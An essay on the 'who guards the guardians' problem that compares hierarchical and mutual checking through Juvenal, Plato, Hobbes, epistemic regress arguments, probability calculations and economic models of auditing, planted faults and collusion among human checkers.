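# Who Checks the Checkers? Mutual Checking as an Alternative to an Endless Chain of Overseers

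## The question of who checks the checkers

Oversight means giving one party, the overseer or checker, the task of examining another's conduct or work and reporting or acting on the faults it finds. Auditors oversee company accounts, courts oversee the police, and AI developers use some AI models to examine the output of others. Overseers can be lazy, mistaken or corrupt like anyone else, which is a reason to oversee them too. The same reason applies to their overseers, and so on, apparently without end, which is called the oversight regress.

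Most organisations respond with hierarchical checking, in which each checker answers only to the one above. A hierarchy must end at a stopping point, meaning an overseer, rule or physical fact that people rely on without checking it further. An old alternative is mutual checking, in which the overseers also check one another, directly or in a circle, so that none of them goes unchecked. Separated branches of government and scientists who review each other's papers work partly this way. People disagree over whether mutual checking ends the regress or only hides it.

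### Juvenal's warders and Plato's guardians

The usual statement of the problem comes from Juvenal's *Satire 6*, a Roman satire on marriage written early in the second century. Juvenal imagines old friends advising a husband to lock his wife indoors, but asks "who will ward the warders?" The wife foresees the plan and begins her affairs with the guards. In a longer version of the same lines, the guards keep quiet in return for sex, and "participation seals their lips". They know what is going on but have a reason to hide it, which makes this a case of collusion, an open or tacit agreement between checker and checked to hide a fault.

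People have long asked this question about more than the household. In *Trust, Adjudication and the Quis Custodiet Problem*, the political theorist Geoffrey Brennan (2000) calls it, in a sense, the central normative question of public choice theory, the branch of economics that treats officials as self-interested. Brennan quotes David Hume's maxim that whoever designs a constitution should suppose every man a knave.

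In Plato's *Republic*, written about five centuries before Juvenal, Glaucon dismisses the worry. Socrates and his friends are designing a city ruled by guardians. When Socrates says that guardians must not get drunk, Glaucon agrees, saying it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard. In *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) described Plato as an optimist and Juvenal as a cynic.

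The contrast is a little too neat, because Glaucon is talking about wine, and the dialogue later adds many precautions against bad guardians. The city watches candidates from childhood, tests them with pain, fear and pleasure, and rejects those who waver. Those who pass may own no private property beyond necessities, and anyone may walk into their houses. Socrates fears that guardians could turn on the citizens, as sheepdogs sometimes turn on the sheep. When Glaucon says that their education has surely been good enough to prevent this, Socrates won't say that it has. Plato's guardians therefore need no guard largely because other people have already checked them, and the regress can start again with whoever runs the tests.

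### The regress as a set of premises

A regress argument is easier to assess once its assumptions are on the table. The philosopher Oliver Black (1988), in *Infinite Regresses of Justification*, gave a general form for such arguments: a few premises, each plausible, that together generate an endless series, plus a premise that no such series exists. At least one premise must be false, and the dispute is over which. Black's own subject was the justification of beliefs. For oversight, the premises are these:

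1. Every overseer has an overseer.
2. No overseer oversees itself.
3. Nobody below an overseer oversees it, even indirectly.
4. The number of overseers is finite.

"Below" here means everyone an overseer checks, everyone those people check, and so on. The argument also assumes that there is at least one overseer.

To see the conflict, suppose there are N overseers and pick any one, o₁. Its overseer, o₂, must be someone else, since nobody oversees itself. o₂ also has an overseer, o₃, who cannot be o₂ for the same reason and cannot be o₁ because o₁ is below o₂. In general, everyone earlier in the chain is below oₖ, so the overseer of oₖ must be new to the chain. Once the chain includes all N overseers, nobody is left to oversee the last one.

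An endless series is not a problem in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* gives the natural numbers as an example. Each number has a successor, which is harmless because nobody supposed that the numbers would run out. A regress becomes an objection when we have independent reason to think the things in question are finite in number, as overseers plainly are.

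The ban on oversight from below is the least secure of the four premises. Two accountants can audit each other's books without contradiction, because nothing in the meaning of "oversees" rules out mutual oversight. "Earlier than" is different, since its meaning prevents two events from each being earlier than the other. The premise is attractive if we picture oversight as rank, with the checker above the checked, but it has little support where checking does not depend on rank.

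### What each way out gives up

Accepting a trusted stopping point means giving up the premise that every overseer has an overseer. The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) argues for this in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*. Auditors scrutinise accounts, examiners mark candidates and police investigate crimes, and we can ask whether each of these groups is trustworthy. O'Neill thinks this old question has no complete answer: "At some point we just have to trust." O'Neill wants people to place trust with care, but argues against expecting another layer of control to supply a guarantee. O'Neill adds that reports of public mistrust in Britain grew during the same years that audit and targets spread through its public services. That timing proves little about causes, but it counts against the hope that more checking reliably produces more trust.

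Plato's guardians also fit here, though he describes the ideal candidate as "a good guardian of himself", which would give up the ban on self-oversight instead. Black describes self-support as the limiting case of a circle, one that has shrunk to a point.

Lie-Panis (2026), in *Julie Lie-Panis on Guarding the Guardians*, argues that the chain of overseers can stop because guarding the guards is an easier problem than the one the guards were hired to solve. In this model, an institution creates strong incentives to cooperate but needs only small contributions to run. If the institution is efficient, the contributions are small enough that concern for reputation keeps people making them, and no further guard is necessary. This requires that others can observe what people do, and below a certain chance of observation, reputation stops working and cooperation collapses. One might reply that reputation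 is just a loose form of mutual checking, in which everybody watches everybody else a little.

Societies can drift towards an endless chain of overseers, even though few people would propose one. In *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust*, the sociologist Susan Shapiro (2016) examines the guardians of trust between strangers: licensing rules, policing, specialists in control, and arrangements resembling insurance. She finds that these protections create new openings for abuse, and that people sometimes respond to a failure of trust by placing even more trust in others.

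Even an infinite supply of overseers might not help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with a borrowed bag of sugar. Anne borrows it from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi. If the chain ends, the last lender supplied the sugar, but if it never ends, nobody did. Similarly, if an auditor's word is good only because a second auditor vouches for it, and so on forever, it is hard to say where the reliability came from. Some philosophers reply that each link still has an explanation, and that only the existence of the whole series lacks one. The analogy also raises a problem for circles of checkers, since three people who can borrow only from one another have no sugar to start with. Whether a chain or a circle works depends largely on whether each check only passes reliability along or adds new information, as an inspector does by looking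 into the fridge.

That leaves the ban on oversight from below, which mutual checking gives up. The criminologist John Braithwaite draws the contrast most explicitly, in *Accountability and Responsibility Through Restorative Justice*. A hierarchy is in trouble when its top guardian is corrupt, and Braithwaite thinks police departments and whole states do tend to become corrupt from the top down. The only remedy within a hierarchy is to add a guardian above the corrupt one, and if the new guardian is also corrupt, yet another is needed. If the guardians are arranged in a circle instead, each can check every other. No guardian is at the top, so a single corrupt appointment doesn't leave the whole structure without a check.

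Braithwaite's example is restorative justice, in which victims, offenders and others affected by a wrong meet to decide how to repair it. If such a meeting abuses its power, a prosecutor can step in. A court, the press or a human rights group can check the prosecutor, and so can another meeting, by complaining to an ombudsman. The more separate centres of power a society has, the more of these checks are available. *On Speaking Softly and Carrying Big Sticks* (Braithwaite, 1997) had already extended the separation of powers from public bodies to private ones.

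The diagram of guardians in a circle shows that mutual checking needs no (n+1)th guardian, but it does not show that the guardians will use their power to check. Braithwaite does not rely on the circle alone, because people who deliberate face to face can fall into groupthink. Each group therefore also needs a check from a separate source of power outside it. To keep that source from becoming a new top overseer, Braithwaite arranges the groups in a larger circle.

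Some evidence suggests that inside and outside checks catch different things. Braithwaite cites a survey by Roche of 25 restorative justice programmes in six countries. People in the meetings more often intervened against outcomes that were too harsh, and higher authorities against outcomes that were too lenient. Overall, accountability within the meeting mattered more in practice. These meetings dealt with particular offences, though, and powerful institutions watching one another may behave differently.

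In *Guarding the guardians*, the economists Guimaraes and Sheedy (2017) ask what can restrain the powerful when nobody stands above them. In their model, self-interested rulers face the threat of rebellion from both inside and outside their own group. Sharing power lets them commit to laws they would otherwise break later, because more people then benefit from the existing order and want to defend it.

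### Three inspectors

The word "circle" has so far covered arrangements that work quite differently from one another. For example, three food inspectors, A, B and C, might work in a town where restaurant owners sometimes offer bribes. Each inspects some of the kitchens and can also be told to revisit kitchens that a colleague has passed.

| Arrangement | Who checks whom | Checks needed | Who goes unchecked | Who could expose A |
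|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | B checks A, C checks B | 2 | C | B |
| Pair | A and B check each other | 2 | C, who is outside the pair | B |
| Circle | A checks B, B checks C, C checks A | 3 | Nobody | C |
| Full web | Each checks both others | 6 | Nobody | B and C |

Braithwaite's circle is a full web, because every guardian can check every other. The arrangement affects how inspectors can collude. In a pair, A and B can agree to overlook each other's dirty kitchens. If they fall out and accuse each other, an outsider has only one inspector's word against another's. In a one-way circle of three, A cannot return C's silence directly, because A checks B. All three would have to join a trade of silence, although C may still accept cash from A. Each inspector also has only one checker, so if C does no checking, nobody checks A. A full web of three gives each inspector two checkers, but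 the number of checks rises steeply as inspectors are added. Ten inspectors need 10 checks in a circle and 90 in a full web.

Suppose that A and C both take bribes and only B is honest. In the circle, B catches C, but nobody catches A, because only C checks A. In the full web, B catches both. But if dismissing an inspector takes two votes out of three, A and C will outvote B and keep their jobs.

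B's defeat shows why a check needs both detection, which is finding a fault, and sanction, which is imposing a consequence for it. Juvenal's warders had detected everything, and it made no difference. Detection and sanction are often the work of different people. In Braithwaite's example, a company's auditor must give a true public account of the books but is not responsible for the firm's performance. Likewise, a mother at a restorative justice meeting can protest that the police mistreated her son, which in a courtroom she could do only if someone called her as a witness. Her protest provides detection, but any sanction has to come from a body with power over the police.

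Honest inspectors can fail as well. If A, B and C all learned the job from a manual that gives the wrong safe temperature for a fridge, they will pass the same dangerous kitchens and confirm one another's mistakes. Adding a fourth inspector who learned from the same manual would not help. This is called correlated error, which occurs when several checkers miss the same fault for a shared reason, such as having the same training, interest or method.

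Designers of checking systems often assume a fault bound, an upper limit on how many members of a group are unreliable, such as one in three. People may be relying on this bound without checking it. Checking systems also work better with recheckable evidence, which later checkers can examine afresh because examining it does not use it up. For example, a later inspector can reread a fridge's temperature log but can't smell the kitchen as it was last Tuesday.

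Each kind of evidence on whether mutual checking works can settle only part of the question. Philosophical argument can show whether a circle of checkers could give anyone a reason for trust, or whether there must be a final authority, as Hobbes held about states. With formal models, researchers can work out exactly when selfish checkers will do their job, or how many liars a group can tolerate, but the results apply only if real checkers resemble those in the model. Experiments show what people do when they have to give something up to check, usually in small groups and for modest stakes. The record of working institutions, such as peer review, auditing and the separated powers that Madison defended for the United States, covers high stakes and long periods. However, it rarely offers a clean comparison, and it omits the most successful collusion because nobody detected it. With AI models,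 researchers can plant a known fault and run the same test thousands of times, but a result for one generation of models may not hold for the next.

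## Philosophical arguments: can a circle of checkers justify trust?

Thomas Hobbes thought that every state must contain somebody whom nobody checks. In *Leviathan* (1651), he lists opinions that he thought could destroy a state. One is that the sovereign, the person or assembly with supreme power, must obey the law like everyone else. Hobbes replies that a law above the sovereign requires a judge above the sovereign, with the power to punish. That judge would then be the real sovereign. If the judge must obey the law too, the state needs a third power to punish the judge, "and so continually without end". He also thought that sovereigns cannot bind themselves, because whoever makes a law can repeal it.

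Hobbes had already given a fuller version in *De Cive* (1642). He argued that whoever limits a power must be more powerful than whoever is bound by those limits. This greater power is either unlimited or limited by a still greater one, and the chain ends in a power limited only by the combined strength of all the citizens. Either a king or a council can hold this power, so the argument doesn't specifically favour monarchy.

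Hobbes also considers people who try to avoid a supreme power by meeting once, agreeing on articles of government and setting punishments for anyone who breaks them. He answers that the meeting itself had absolute power. If the meeting disbands for good, either somebody still has the power to punish offenders, and is therefore supreme, or nobody does and the state has dissolved too.

Hobbes rejects the premise that every overseer has an overseer, one of the four behind the oversight regress. He keeps the ban on oversight from below, which is the easiest part of his argument to attack.

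### Limits without a ladder

Hobbes's argument depends on the word "greater", which rules out a circle by definition, just as "earlier than" does. But people can limit each other without either being greater overall. If a charity's chair and treasurer must both sign every cheque, each limits what the other can spend, though neither is the other's superior. They need no third officer above them to make the limits work.

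A state can divide its powers in a similar way. In *Getting past Hobbes*, the philosopher Joshua Cohen describes a system in which the population accepts different bodies as supreme in different areas, such as foreign policy, raising revenue and judging cases. A foreign policy that costs money requires two bodies to agree. Each body can do the work that suits it, and citizens may keep more of their liberty because no single body can do everything.

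Hobbes knew about such systems and disliked them. In *Leviathan* he imagines a state in which an assembly raises the money, one man commands, and laws need the consent of both and of a third body. He calls this three factions rather than one state. He compares it to a man he once saw with another man growing out of his side, and says the comparison would have been exact if another had grown out of the other side.

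Hobbes's serious objection is that nobody can settle a dispute between the bodies. As Cohen reconstructs it, the bodies will sometimes need to act together and fail to agree. Subjects will then side with different bodies, or feel no basic loyalty to any, and the quarrel may become a civil war. Hobbes blamed England's civil war largely on the belief that power was properly divided between the king, the Lords and the Commons. He also doubted that citizens gain anything from the division in quiet times, because bodies that agree control each citizen as completely as a single ruler would.

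The charity's cheques suggest a partial answer. If the chair and treasurer disagree about buying a van, they need no judge, because under the two-signature rule the charity doesn't buy it. But if they disagree about paying the rent, the charity may lose its building. So two bodies that limit each other can do without a judge when doing nothing is tolerable. Hobbes was thinking of invasion and rebellion, when doing nothing usually isn't tolerable. Only the record of real governments can show how often deadlock does serious harm.

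Another answer is to write rules that set out who decides what. Critics of *Leviathan* can point to the United States, and *Locating Sovereignty in Systems of Divided and Limited Government* argues that complex systems like the American one may escape Hobbes's regress if definite rules govern them. The authority to make a decision must also come with the power to enforce it.

Hobbes would ask who interprets the rules. According to the philosopher Jean Hampton, whose account Walsh (2022) summarises, Hobbes feared that people would interpret the limits on the sovereign in whatever way protected them, and that nobody would have the authority to settle the resulting conflicts. They would then return to the state of nature, Hobbes's name for life without government. A supreme court could give the final interpretation, but then the court seems to be the final overseer, with no limits on its own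 power.

Courts, however, usually have no army. Hobbes thought this made them useless as a separate power, because if one party judged and another carried out the judgment, "nothing would be done". He concluded that the same party must hold both powers. Someone who favours mutual checking can draw the opposite conclusion. A court that depends on others to carry out its judgments may have the final say on what the rules mean, but the others can check it by refusing to act. They can, however, refuse for bad reasons as well as good ones.

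Something still has to enforce the rules. For the charity, the bank does this by rejecting any cheque with only one signature. In a state, the nearest equivalent is the many clerks, soldiers and citizens who might refuse to obey a body that oversteps its role. Hobbes comes close to admitting this when he says that the sovereign's only limit is the combined strength of the citizens. He denies that they have a right to use that strength against the sovereign, but even an absolute ruler depends on their obedience.

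The regress therefore doesn't show that divided authority is impossible, and Cohen notes that Hobbes accepted that such systems can last a long time in favourable conditions. Hobbes must also claim that a single unlimited authority is more likely to keep the peace. Cohen, following John Locke, argues that even if this is true, the risks of living under an unlimited authority outweigh the benefits.

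### Conferring authority and giving evidence

Overseers need authority to do their work, and we need reasons to believe that they do it well. A circle of checkers may be able to supply the reasons even if it can't supply the authority. *Legal Validity and the Infinite Regress* (Black, 1996) draws a similar distinction for legal rules. One rule can justify another by giving some body the power to adopt it, as a constitution gives a parliament the power to pass statutes. A rule can also justify another when its own validity is a reason to believe that the other is valid.

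Black argues that rules cannot confer power in a circle, and that a chain of such rules must stop somewhere. The legal philosopher Hans Kelsen ended the chain with a "highest norm" from which all the others get their validity. Black instead ends it with rules that are valid because they grew up gradually as customs, without any authority adopting them. But Black thinks a circle is possible if each rule only gives us a reason to believe that another is valid.

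The three food inspectors illustrate both halves of this. If A's licence must come from B, B's from C, and C's from A, none of them could have issued the first licence. They could renew one another's licences for ever, but somebody outside the circle, or some accepted custom, must have got them started. Evidence doesn't need a start of this kind. If two old maps of the same coast agree, each is some reason to think the other is accurate, whichever we look at first. In the same way, C's findings can support A's reports while A's reports support C's findings.

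### Trust handed on and trust from the whole

Philosophers have argued about circles of evidence for much longer than about inspectors, mostly by asking what justifies a belief. *The Regress Problem* (Atkinson and Peijnenburg, 2017) gives the example of a neighbour who warns of an escaped snake. The neighbour heard about it from the police, who heard from the director of the zoo, who heard from the curator of the reptile house. At each step we can ask why we should believe the source.

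The ancient sceptic Agrippa held that this questioning can go only three ways: we can give reasons for ever, stop at an unsupported reason, or argue in a circle. Sceptics rejected the circle because if two claims each depend on the other to be convincing, we have no reason to believe either. The same objection applies to two inspectors whose only credentials are each other's recommendations.

Coherentists disagree with the sceptics. They hold that a whole system of beliefs is justified when its parts fit together well, and that a single belief is justified by belonging to such a system. This is more than arguing in a circle, and Atkinson and Peijnenburg call the simple loop a degenerate form of coherentist justification. One difficulty for the theory, they report, is that nobody has found a simple definition of how, or how well, beliefs must fit together.

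The dispute is partly about whether inspectors can only pass trust along or can also create it by checking one another. If they can only pass it along, like the borrowed bag of sugar, a circle has none to pass. But some properties come from how parts are arranged rather than from any one part. Three poles leaning against one another can stay up even though each would fall over alone. If trust works like this, a circle may produce it.

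Checking can resemble the poles when each checker adds evidence that the others' reports have to fit. Suppose A reports that a fridge is cold enough. C later measures the temperature, B reads the restaurant's log, and the hospital records no cases of food poisoning. A false report from A would need either luck or a good deal of cooperation to match all of this. C and B would have added no evidence if they had merely countersigned A's report.

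Checkers that support one another still need some support from outside the circle, though. A novel or a fraudulent set of accounts can be coherent without being true. In the earlier paper on the regress of beliefs, Black makes a similar criticism of the theory that people are justified in a belief if they can answer their community's objections. Black argues that convincing the objectors doesn't make the belief any more likely to be true.

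Black's own solution is that the reasons for a belief can end in an experience. Someone who seems to see something white has a reason to believe that they do, and the experience isn't another belief that needs support. Similarly, checking can end in something other than an overseer, such as a thermometer reading in a restaurant inspection. Thermometers can be wrong and people can tamper with them, but they have no motives that could bias the result.

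### When agreement counts as evidence

Several witnesses can tell the same story and all be wrong. The usual reply is that their agreement is evidence when they are independent, and a short calculation shows how strong that evidence is.

Suppose two witnesses report the same three-digit number from the plate of a car that drove away from an accident. Each had only a one in five chance of reading it correctly, and otherwise guessed at random. If they did not confer, both would give the right number about 4% of the time and the same wrong number only about 0.06% of the time. So when they agree, they are right about 98% of the time, although each alone is right only about 20% of the time.

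If the second witness copied the first, the number has only about a 20% chance of being right, the same as before the second witness spoke. Correlated errors can weaken the evidence from agreement in much the same way, even between people who have never met. And if neither witness saw the plate, the number they agree on has one chance in a thousand of being right, the same as any other number. Independence is therefore not enough, because agreement can greatly increase reliability only when the witnesses are at least slightly reliable to begin with.

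This answers part of the sceptics' objection to circles, but only for checkers who each have some contact with the facts. It also suggests that agreement between checkers is often weaker evidence than it looks. Most checks end in a pass, so two inspectors who never visit a kitchen can agree by passing every one. Their agreement is better evidence if both separately report that the fridge behind the bar was at 11 degrees and had a torn seal.

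Mutual checking can also weaken the independence that makes it valuable. Inspectors who regularly check one another learn what their colleagues look for and may read each other's reports before writing their own. Having them record their findings first would prevent simple copying, but not errors that come from using the same manual.

### How much the top of the chain matters

In *Fading Foundations*, Atkinson and Peijnenburg found that when each link in a chain gives only probable support, the influence of distant links fades. Doubts about the last overseer therefore need not spread all the way down, although people who worry about the regress usually assume they do.

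The effect is easy to calculate for overseers. Call an overseer sound if they do the job honestly and competently. Suppose that each has a 0.95 probability of being sound if the next one up is sound, and 0.60 if the next one up is not. Let *q* be the probability that the next one up is sound. Then the probability *p* that this overseer is sound is:

*p* = 0.95*q* + 0.60(1 − *q*) = 0.60 + 0.35*q*

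*p* is 0.35 higher when we are certain the next overseer is sound than when we are certain they are unsound. For an overseer two levels up, the difference is 0.35², and for one *n* levels up it is 0.35ⁿ. The table shows the probability that the overseer at the bottom is sound, given what we know about one further up and nothing about those in between.

| Levels up | If that overseer is sound | If that overseer is unsound | Difference (percentage points) |
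|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.00% | 60.00% | 35.00 |
| 2 | 93.25% | 81.00% | 12.25 |
| 3 | 92.64% | 88.35% | 4.29 |
| 5 | 92.35% | 91.82% | 0.53 |

Whether the overseer five levels up is honest hardly affects the probability at the bottom. As the chain gets longer, that probability settles at the value where *p* and *q* are equal, which is 0.60 ÷ 0.65, or about 0.92. With these numbers, we could be fairly confident in an inspector without knowing who is at the top or whether there is a top.

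The fading depends on the 0.60, however, which is the probability that someone is sound under an unsound overseer, perhaps because of their training, their conscience or a worry that somebody else will find out. If that probability were zero, each level would multiply the probability of soundness by 0.95. Even under a perfectly sound top overseer, someone 14 levels down would have less than an even chance of being sound, and in an endless chain the probability would fall to zero. If we also raised the 0.95 to 1, everyone would be exactly as sound as whoever is at the top.

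A circle behaves in much the same way. With the original numbers, let *x* and *y* be the probabilities that two inspectors who check each other are sound. Then *x* = 0.60 + 0.35*y* and *y* = 0.60 + 0.35*x*, and the only solution is about 0.92 for both inspectors. Larger circles give the same answer. But if an inspector is sound with probability 1 when its checker is sound and 0 when its checker is not, the equations become *x* = *y* and *y* = *x*. Any probability from 0 to 1 satisfies them, so the circle gives no reason to trust or distrust the inspectors.

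Arranging overseers in a circle instead of a chain therefore makes them more trustworthy only if it changes the two starting numbers. The circle might raise those numbers, because more people can expose a bad overseer, but it might also lower them, because members have more opportunities to trade favours.

The result depends heavily on the starting numbers. If the 0.60 were 0.20, the chain would settle at 0.80 instead of 0.92, and an overseer five levels up would still make a difference of about 24 percentage points. The number could be that low if the inspector and the superior shared a manual, because whatever made the superior unsound would probably have affected the inspector too.

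Neither the chain nor the circle can supply these numbers. To estimate the 0.60, somebody would have to find overseers whose own overseers were unsound and count how many did the job properly anyway. That requires a way to recognise proper work without relying on what the same overseers say. An investigator could plant a fault in a kitchen and then send inspectors there, measure old samples again, or wait to see which restaurants make people ill.

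The question of who checks the investigator is less damaging here than it was for Hobbes, because a small error in the 0.60 changes the answer only slightly, and a second investigator can repeat the count. A harder problem is that the numbers may change, because inspectors who learn that nobody above them is paying attention may neglect their work. The 0.60 that was accurate last year will then be too high. How far the true figure falls depends on what an inspector gains by neglecting the job and loses if caught.

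## Models of incentives: when self-interested checkers do their job

An inspector who cares only about money and free time will check a kitchen if checking leaves them better off than staying at home. Economists often model checkers this way. They set out what each person can do and what everyone gains or loses as a result. They then look for an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which nobody could do better by changing only their own conduct. If honest checking is an equilibrium, a checker who expects the others to check honestly has a selfish reason to do the same.

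Whether honest checking is an equilibrium depends on what the checkers can do. In the lecture that compared Plato with Juvenal, Hurwicz rejected the claim that an equilibrium must enforce itself, since nobody gains by departing from it. The usual calculation counts only the moves that the rules permit, and somebody with nothing to gain from a legal move may still gain from an illegal one. The answer may therefore differ between a model in which inspectors can only work or stay at home and one in which they can also lie and take bribes.

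### Conscience, voters and a circle of guards

Some rules need no human guard. Hurwicz mentions parking lots with devices that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit. For rules that do need guards, he offers four ways to avoid an endless series of them.

One way to end the chain of overseers is to find what Hurwicz calls intervenors, people whose own ethical standards rule out corruption and who have enough power, money or public respect to restrain the guardians below them. Hurwicz thought they might be rare but did exist, and that well-functioning societies try to choose their judges and rulers from among them. This solution relies on trusting the intervenors, so it gives up the assumption that everyone is selfish.

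Voters can also act as the last guardians. Suppose the officers who enforce a safety law and their supervisors are all corrupt, but the supervisors are elected. The voters want the law's protection and can vote the supervisors out, so the supervisors have a selfish reason to make the officers do their job. The arrangement is a kind of circle, because the officers also police the voters. It works only if the voters find out about the corruption.

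Ambition can sometimes also motivate checkers who don't face election. Hurwicz describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage to their own supervisors. Unelected higher judicial officials ended this with a sting operation, which helped their careers and protected them from blame.

The remaining possibility is a circle of three. Guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3. Hurwicz says the circle works if watching someone makes them truthful, but this assumes that selfish guards will watch properly, which is what we wanted to know. In *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?*, a paper mainly about evidence that runs out as investigators use it, Strulovici (2020) points out that Hurwicz never analysed the circle formally and left out corruption among the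 guards. Each guard's task is also endless, because checking a guard includes checking how that guard checks the next one, and so on around the circle.

### A circle of auditors

*Peer discipline and incentives within groups* (Levine and Modica, 2016) supplies much of the missing analysis. It models a group of at least three identical members who agree to do something that each would rather leave to the others. For example, farmers might agree to spend time lobbying for a subsidy. Each member then keeps or breaks the agreement, and one or more rounds of auditing may follow.

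The members form a circle, and in each round everyone decides whether to audit the neighbour on one side. In round one, the auditor looks for signs that the neighbour broke the original agreement, in round two for signs that the neighbour skipped the round-one audit, and so on. Each auditor privately sees either a good signal or a bad one. Bad signals are more likely when the neighbour has misbehaved, but sometimes appear when the neighbour has done nothing wrong. An auditor who sees a bad signal punishes the neighbour, perhaps by shutting them out of the group for a while.

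Auditing takes effort and finding a fault earns no reward, so the only selfish reason to audit is to avoid being punished later for skipping it. This incentive fails if members know which round is the last. Nobody would audit in that round, because nobody could punish them afterwards. Members would then have no reason to audit in the round before, since nobody would check that they had, and so on back to the original agreement, which nobody would have a selfish reason to keep. Levine and Modica avoid this by making the end random. After every round there is some chance of another, so auditors who skip their work always risk punishment.

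Their first theorem states when this works. Let *P* be the cost of a punishment to the person who receives it, and *c* the cost of carrying out an audit. Let *d* be the amount by which skipping an audit raises the chance of a bad signal. *G* is the gain to deter, which is what a member gains by breaking the agreement, divided by the amount that breaking it raises the chance of a bad signal. If members would not keep the agreement anyway, auditing can make them keep it when:

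- *P* is at least *G*, so that the punishment is large enough to deter a breach;
- *c* is no more than *dP* for the first audit, and less than *dP* for later ones, so that skipping an audit can cost more than it saves.

These conditions are also necessary. Audits and punishments are costly, so the group should make each round no more likely than the conditions require. The best probability for the first round is *G*/*P*, and after each round the best probability of another is *c*/(*dP*).

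Suppose that a punishment costs 100, the gain to deter is 30, an audit costs 20, and skipping an audit raises the chance of a bad signal by 0.5. The first round takes place with probability 30/100 = 0.3, and each further round with probability 20/(0.5 × 100) = 0.4. A member who skips an audit saves 20. But there is a 0.4 chance of another round, in which the risk of punishment is 0.5 higher, so skipping raises the expected punishment by 0.4 × 0.5 × 100 = 20. The saving and the added expected punishment are equal, and a slightly higher chance of another round would make auditing the better choice.

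The expected number of rounds is 0.3 × (1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + ...) = 0.3/0.6, or half a round. There is no audit at all 70% of the time. The probability of reaching a fifth round is less than 1%, and of reaching a tenth less than one in 10,000. The chain of checks has no fixed limit, and the possibility of another round is enough to keep selfish members honest, even though the chain is rarely long. A group of three can carry out all the checks.

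Since everyone keeps the agreement in this equilibrium, any member the auditors punish is innocent. If innocent members get a bad signal 10% of the time, each round still reduces a member's payoff by 20 for the audit and by another 10, on average, for undeserved punishment. With half a round expected, each member's expected loss is 15, so the agreement is worth enforcing only if it is worth more than 15 to each member.

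The expected number of rounds rises steeply as audits become more costly. If an audit cost 45 instead of 20, each round would lead to another with probability 0.9, and the group should expect three rounds. At a cost of 50 the audits would never stop, and above 50 members would not audit even if another round were certain.

Levine and Modica show that many other ways of matching auditors with members work as well as the circle, provided that each audit has the same chance of being audited in turn. They require at least three members to avoid having the same two people repeatedly audit each other, because those two could easily agree to stop.

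Larger groups can also agree to stop auditing once the lobbying is over, because audits can no longer change who took part and everyone would be better off without them. Members who foresee this will not fear the audits, so they will not keep the original agreement. Levine and Modica reply that bringing everybody together again takes time and effort, and that the group can deliberately make it harder. In their extreme example, members smash their phones with a hammer at the end of the first meeting.

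With the same numbers and the same 10% error rate, the remaining audits and punishments cost each member an average of 15 just before the first round might start, and 20 at the end of any round that takes place. To deter members from meeting to cancel them, such a meeting must therefore cost each member at least 20. If the first meeting costs as much, members would hold it only if the agreement were worth at least 35 to each of them. Mutual checking in this model depends on the checkers being able to reach an agreement at the start but finding it hard to reach another later.

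Whether members audit also depends on what they expect of one another. A member who believes that nobody else will ever audit expects auditing to cost 20 and prevent nothing, so it is also an equilibrium for nobody to audit. Levine and Modica let the group choose the better equilibrium at its first meeting, but inspectors who join an office where nobody checks anything don't get that choice.

The group's agreement does not have to be good for anyone else. Levine and Modica study what they call a collusive group, and one of their examples is the unwritten rule that police officers do not report each other's misconduct. In 1971 the New York officer Frank Serpico told the Knapp Commission, an inquiry into police corruption, that honest officers could not act against misconduct without fear of ridicule or reprisal from their colleagues. Levine and Modica suggest that officers who fail to tell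 their colleagues about an informer also risk reprisals. If so, officers can use mutual checking to keep one another corrupt, though Levine and Modica admit that they based this suggestion partly on films.

### Paying a monitor to find planted faults

A circle needs several checkers who can punish one another, but Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, proposed a contract that can make a single monitor work even when nobody else can see whether they do.

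Rahman's 2010 draft of the paper begins with Ann, a restaurant owner who is too busy to compare the till with the bills each night and pays Bob to do it. If she pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting none, he can make that report without counting the money. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie, but no reason to count either.

Ann's solution is to take some money from the till herself on some nights, without telling Bob. On those nights she pays him only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob can't be sure of his wage unless he counts the money.

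Rahman works out the payments for a monitor called Robinson and a worker called Friday. Suppose their employer secretly tells Friday to shirk on a random 10% of days, and watching Friday takes Robinson effort worth $1. Robinson earns $1.11 for reporting work when Friday was told to work, $10 for reporting shirking when Friday was told to shirk, and nothing for a wrong report.

If Robinson watches, he is always right and earns $2 a day on average, or $1 after subtracting the effort. If he stays in bed and always reports that Friday worked, he is right 90% of the time and earns $1 on average. If he always reports that Friday shirked, he is right 10% of the time and also averages $1. Guessing is therefore no better than watching. It becomes worse if the employer raises both payments a little.

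The employer loses a day of Friday's work each time a fault is planted. The employer can plant faults less often, but the reward for catching one must then be larger. If Friday shirks on only 1% of days, the reward is $100. The employer could instead plant something harmless for Robinson to report. Rahman suggests having Friday change the colour of his socks.

Many organisations already do something similar. Rahman notes that the US airport security agency adds images of bombs to the screens its inspectors watch. Police departments have left wallets of marked money near officers to see whether they would hand them in.

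The employer must keep the instructions secret and pay what the contract promises, which raises the question of who monitors the employer. Rahman answers with a version that adds a second worker, Saturday. Robinson and the workers pay one another, and the payments always add up to zero, so the employer has no money at stake and no reason to lie about the instructions or the reports. The chain of overseers can therefore end with the employer, as long as nobody offers the employer a bribe.

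Collusion between Robinson and Friday is a more immediate threat. Friday can tell Robinson what his instructions were. Robinson then reports correctly from his bed and keeps the whole $2, so he would pay Friday up to $1 a day for the information. Friday no longer has to work either, because Robinson's report will match the instructions whatever Friday does.

Rahman calls this a notable weakness. Different payments can remove Friday's reason to tell Robinson the truth for free, but with only one worker they can't stop Robinson from paying Friday to tell him. Rahman says that a second worker would make it possible to prevent this collusion too. Strulovici adds that the method suits repeated tasks such as airport screening, where faults are easy to fake, if the employer keeps promises and does not collude with the people being tested.

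### Bribes along a chain

Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, asks what happens when a checker who finds a fault can take a bribe to stay silent. In the model, a suspect may have committed a crime. Monitor 1 chooses whether to investigate, at a cost, and then either accuses the suspect or reports finding nothing, which ends the case.

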